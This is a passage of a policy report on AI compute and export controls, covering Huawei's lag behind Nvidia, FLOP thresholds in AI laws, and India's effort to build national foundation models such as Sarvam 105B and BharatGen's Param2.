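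Huawei is far from replacing Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that it would produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, made that comparison from satellite images and projected that Horinger would stay far behind until at least 2028. Both articles attribute Huawei's lag to export controls. Huawei also got help from abroad. RAND cited reports that TSMC had made at least hundreds of thousands of chip components for it in breach of the rules.

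DeepSeek has nonetheless begun to serve users on Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported DeepSeek's disclosure on 1 December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Over two hours, the system produced about 138 tokens a second for each stream of text. Serving users is easier to move to new chips than training, and DeepSeek apparently trained the earlier V4-Flash on Blackwells. Its published code also runs on Blackwells. But DeepSeek has now done the work to support Huawei's chips for at least part of its operations, which makes lasting dependence on Nvidia look less likely.

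### Compute thresholds

Export controls limit who can get chips, while some AI laws place duties on the developer of any model whose training exceeds a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

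Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of that amount. The further training that produced R1 added only about 5 per cent to the chip-hours, so R1, the model that alarmed investors around the world, was also well below the threshold.

The problem gets worse as methods improve. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was threefold. Suppose that a model needs exactly 10²⁵ FLOP in the year a law takes effect. The compute needed to match it then falls as follows:

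| Years later | At threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

At the faster rate, a developer could match the original model after three years with less than half a per cent of the compute. Regulators could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but it would then cover many developers who train less efficiently and whose models are much weaker. The European Commission can change the threshold, and can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

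Higher thresholds have the same weakness. A 2025 California law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used less than that to train most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. A regulator who looked only for models above 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed them.

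The new limit on overseas data centres is also fixed. A Chinese company that rented the computing power of just under 760 H800s could repeat V3's entire training in about five months, and better methods will shorten that. It could also divide the work among several providers. The rule counts linked data centres together, but Tang and Tran reported experts' warning that regulators may need a threshold ten times lower to catch a company that can split a job across ten clusters. Regulators would then have to monitor many more ordinary customers.

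Compute still matters when methods become more efficient. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown argued that better methods let more developers reach any given level of ability, and let those with the most compute reach a higher one. RAND made this argument about DeepSeek, whose published techniques American companies with many more chips can also use. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

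Suppose one company has ten times the compute of another, both adopt every new method at once, and neither buys more chips. The larger company keeps its tenfold advantage however fast the methods improve. But the smaller company needs about 2.1 years to reach the larger one's present level if efficiency triples each year, and about 1.3 years if it rises sixfold. Export controls can therefore preserve an American lead even as the delay they impose on China gets shorter. For a government that mainly fears what anyone could do with a model of a certain ability, the shorter delay matters more than the lead.

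## Whether India can build its own foundation models

India faced no embargo like the one on China, and Indian cloud companies were offering H100s by January 2025. The Indian government had to decide whether to pay for training Indian models at all, since DeepSeek and others were releasing good ones for free.

### The case for and against national models

One argument for national models is security of supply. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian start-up Sarvam AI, warned in November 2026 that dependence on foreign models could turn India into a digital colony, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Sarvam sells Indian models, so Raghavan has an interest in the argument. But TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) made the similar point that a company that builds its product on an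 American model it uses over the internet can lose that model without warning.

The other argument is about language. India's constitution recognises 22 languages, and foreign developers train their models mostly on English. The government's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (Press Information Bureau, 2026) argues that models must learn from Indian languages and local data to work well in India.

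The opposing view is that India would gain more by spreading the use of AI than by building its own models. A hospital or a bank needs a model that works, wherever it came from, and a developer can adapt a free foreign model to Hindi or Tamil for much less than it costs to train a new one. The cost of reaching a given test score is also falling about thirteenfold a year, so a national model that trails the best free ones may be obsolete soon after its release. Even Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of India's AI programme, said AI's real impact would come from industrial uses, such as railway ticketing and soil monitoring.

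India's need for its own foundation models depends largely on whether foreign developers keep releasing strong open-weight models. Indian companies could keep using the DeepSeek models they have already downloaded even if relations with China broke down, but they might not get newer ones. India would then need engineers with experience training large models, which is a reason to train some models now even if better ones are available.

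### The government's plan and its GPUs

On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, Vaishnaw announced that an Indian model was likely to be ready within six months. Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), the official account of the announcement, also gives a timeline of eight to ten months for several foundation models. The money comes from the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion).

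Most of the plan was older than R1. The government had invited companies to supply GPUs in August 2024 and opened their price offers on 22 January 2025, before Nvidia's shares fell. On 30 January it added a call for proposals to build foundation models, with grants and computing credits for the winners.

The government said it had secured 18,693 GPUs, well above its target of 10,000. It listed 12,896 Nvidia H100s, 1,480 newer Nvidia H200s and 7,200 AMD chips. These add up to 21,576, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. About 10,000 GPUs were available at the start.

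On paper this was plenty. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, and the H100 is at least as good for the purpose:

2,788,000 GPU-hours ÷ 12,896 GPUs ≈ 216 hours, or nine days

The run would also have been cheap. The government quoted 150 rupees per GPU-hour for high-end chips, before a 40 per cent subsidy. At that price, V3's GPU-hours would have cost about 42 crore rupees, or 0.4 per cent of the mission's budget.

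But no Indian team could have done this in nine days. The chips were spread across the facilities of the ten companies that had offered them, so a team couldn't join them into one cluster with the fast links that training needs. Some of the H100s were plug-in cards, which have slower links than the version companies use for large training runs. The mission also had to share the chips among start-ups, universities and government agencies. A team with 1,000 H100s would have needed 116 days, assuming it matched DeepSeek's efficiency and nothing went wrong.

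The calculation also leaves out the failed experiments, data and salaries that DeepSeek's own cost figure omitted. The government made a similar mistake when it said its stock of chips was about nine times DeepSeek's. It compared the chips for a whole country with the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for one training run. SemiAnalysis estimated about 50,000 chips for DeepSeek and its parent company.

The government announced on 30 May 2025 that the pool had grown past 34,000 GPUs, according to Press Information Bureau's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* gives the exact number as 34,381, from 14 providers, with H100s at a subsidised 92 rupees an hour. That is a little over a dollar, compared with the $2 an hour that DeepSeek's engineers had assumed for an H800.

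### American limits on chips and models

India's access to these chips depends on the United States. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries by how freely they could obtain advanced chips and put India outside the least restricted group. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could get a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere in the world, while other companies could get one only for specified locations.

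The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect. TechRepublic and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog say the Commerce Department rescinded it, while the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. The difference would matter if a later administration wanted to revive the rule, but the rule never limited India's purchases.

In June 2026 the United States restricted foreign access to AI models themselves. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after reports that users could get round Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and that this was the government's first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.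 Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the government had lifted the controls on 30 June. Access returned the next day.

India had already been trying to get access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to a small group of American organisations. The June order strengthened the case for avoiding dependence on American models by showing that Washington could cut off a leading model within hours. But the order lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Indian companies could also have protected themselves by keeping a downloaded foreign model in reserve, although it might not have been good enough for the hardest work. An Indian-trained model would have given them the same protection but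 would still have needed American chips.

Buying those chips may also have become slower. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had drawn up a list of approved customers in parts of Asia to stop its chips from reaching China through intermediaries. The reported screening concentrated on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, but analysts interviewed in *New rules of AI chip access* (Singal, 2026) expected Indian buyers to face more paperwork and longer waits, especially start-ups and small cloud companies. They expected little effect on the IndiaAI Mission, because it buys through established providers and can easily show who uses the chips.

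### What Indian teams had built by late 2026

The mission chose 12 organisations to build models. By November 2026 it had approved 20 models, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). Sarvam and BharatGen, a group led by IIT Bombay, had each released several. Soket and ZenteiQ had released foundation models, and Avataar AI had released Varya, which generates video. Gnani, Gan AI, Fractal, Tech Mahindra and Shodh AI were still working on models planned for release over the next 12 to 15 months.

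*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) sorts these models by how much of the work Indian teams did. Agarwal is an official at the agency that runs India's national identity system. The top group includes Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, which Sarvam trained from scratch on H100s in India, and, provisionally, BharatGen's Param2. Varya is in the bottom group because Avataar made it by distilling a video model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

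BharatGen was early to train a model from scratch instead of adapting someone else's. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes a small model with 2.9 billion weights, and more than a quarter of its training text was in Indian languages. The paper was published in July 2025, within the six months that Vaishnaw had promised. The first large model took about a year. Sarvam announced its two models at a summit in India in February 2026. Its previous model was adapted from one by the French company Mistral.

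Sarvam 105B is a mixture of experts, like V3, but much smaller. It has 106 billion weights and uses 10.3 billion of them for each token, compared with 37 billion for V3, so training it on the same amount of text takes a little over a quarter as much computation. Param2 has about 17 billion weights and uses 2.4 billion for each token.

Sarvam 105B scored lower than four foreign open-weight models of roughly the same size in an independent test in April. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reports that it scored 18 on an index that combines many benchmarks, while the foreign models scored between 22 and 33. Sarvam's earlier model had scored 8. Sarvam 105B did relatively well at some tasks that require a series of actions, but it often gave false answers when it should have declined to answer.

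Those results might understate the model's value in India, since its makers designed it for Indian languages. Nvidia and AI4Bharat (2026), in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, tested it in those languages against several free models, including two from Google's Gemma 4 family:

| Test in Indian languages | Sarvam 105B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
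| Advanced science (GPQA) | 72.5 | 84.4 | 79.8 |
| Engineering entrance exam, physics | 66.6 | 90.9 | 87.7 |
| Knowledge of India (MILU) | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 96.5 | 97.8 | 97.3 |
| Usefulness in conversation (IndiVibe) | 83.0 | 77.6 | 72.1 |
| Translation from English, graded by a model | 81.5 | 58.7 | 52.5 |

Sarvam 105B was better at conversation and on one kind of translation test, but its lead is not secure, because Gemma 4 31B won on two other conversation tests and on translation tests that compare a model's output with a human translation. Gemma led by a wide margin in science. The smaller Gemma model uses only about 4 billion weights per token, less than half as many as Sarvam 105B, so using few weights per token doesn't explain why Sarvam trails.

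The researchers used AI to translate many of the test questions from English, and native speakers who checked a sample of the accepted translations judged only 73 per cent valid. Small differences in the table are therefore unreliable.

An unnamed official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models. That figure means little unless we know which test it refers to. In the developers' own results, which Agarwal and Jain compiled in August 2026, Sarvam 105B scored 78.7 on the English version of GPQA, about 84 per cent of the best frontier model's 94.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, it scored 11.2, about 17 per cent of the leader's 64.7. On a test of finding information on the web, it scored a little over half as high as the leader.

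Agarwal and Jain found no standard scores for ten of the 12 funded teams in the areas they surveyed, so those teams can't be compared. They warned that these teams may have good models but not have published results, and proposed that the government consider disclosure when it evaluates the programmes it funds.

### The dispute over Sarvam's Chinese models

In November 2026 Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for other companies and charges them by the token. According to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026), it offers Sarvam 105B, Google's Gemma 4 31B, and Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. All of them run on GPUs in India. Sarvam had become a symbol of Indian independence in AI, and Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) described the angry reaction. Critics asked why a company with public support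 was selling its rivals' work. In the same week, Business Standard reported Raghavan's warning about a digital colony.

Sarvam's other co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, replied that the service ran on GPUs the company had obtained privately, according to Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026). Sarvam had used the government's subsidy to train its 105B model, and the money had gone to the cloud companies that supplied the chips. Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reports that the government also denied any misuse, saying that the support was for developing Indian models and that Sarvam's commercial services were separate.

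The complaint about subsidies therefore looks weak, unless someone shows that the GPUs were not private. Vaishnaw had already proposed hosting DeepSeek in India in January 2025, and hosting Chinese models there keeps customers' data in the country. The episode raises more doubt about the commercial case for national models. Sarvam evidently expects Indian companies to want stronger models than its own, and a business that earns money from running other people's models has less reason to pay for training.

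In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blamed government policy more than Sarvam, arguing that India had picked a few companies to support without building the wider industry they need. Officials told Business Standard that the government might ask critical departments, including defence, to avoid foreign frontier models completely. That would give Indian developers steady income, but departments would have to use weaker models for some work.

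### Chips, data, talent and money

The best-documented shortage is of text in Indian languages. Nvidia and AI4Bharat compared two large public collections of web text, one with more than 14 trillion words of English and the other with about 11 billion words of Hindi, a difference of over a thousand times. They then used AI to translate English documents into 22 Indian languages, which produced about 2.8 trillion tokens that anyone can use. The translations supply vocabulary and grammar, but they add no information about India that wasn't in the English originals.

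Yet a lack of Indian-language text can't be the main reason that Sarvam 105B trails foreign models. It does best in Indian-language conversation and worst on hard reasoning, which it could have learned from the same plentiful English text as those models.

Chips and money are better explanations for that gap. India has enough GPUs for one team to train a model of V3's size, if the mission gives that team a large connected cluster for several weeks. It doesn't have enough to give each of a dozen teams as much compute for experiments as DeepSeek apparently had. TechRepublic considered hardware the hardest gap to close, because India's most advanced AI facilities rely on foreign suppliers for chips and networking equipment. Money limits how many chips India can rent or buy. The mission's budget, which must also cover data, training courses and applications, is about $1.2 billion over several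 years. Anthropic spent roughly eight times as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

There is much less evidence about talent. Sarvam and BharatGen have shown that Indian teams can train models from scratch, which some Indian experts doubted in early 2025. Google's small Gemma model still beat Sarvam 105B on most of the tests in Indian languages. Google may have had more experienced engineers, better data, or far more computing power for experiments, but the scores don't show which of these explains the gap.
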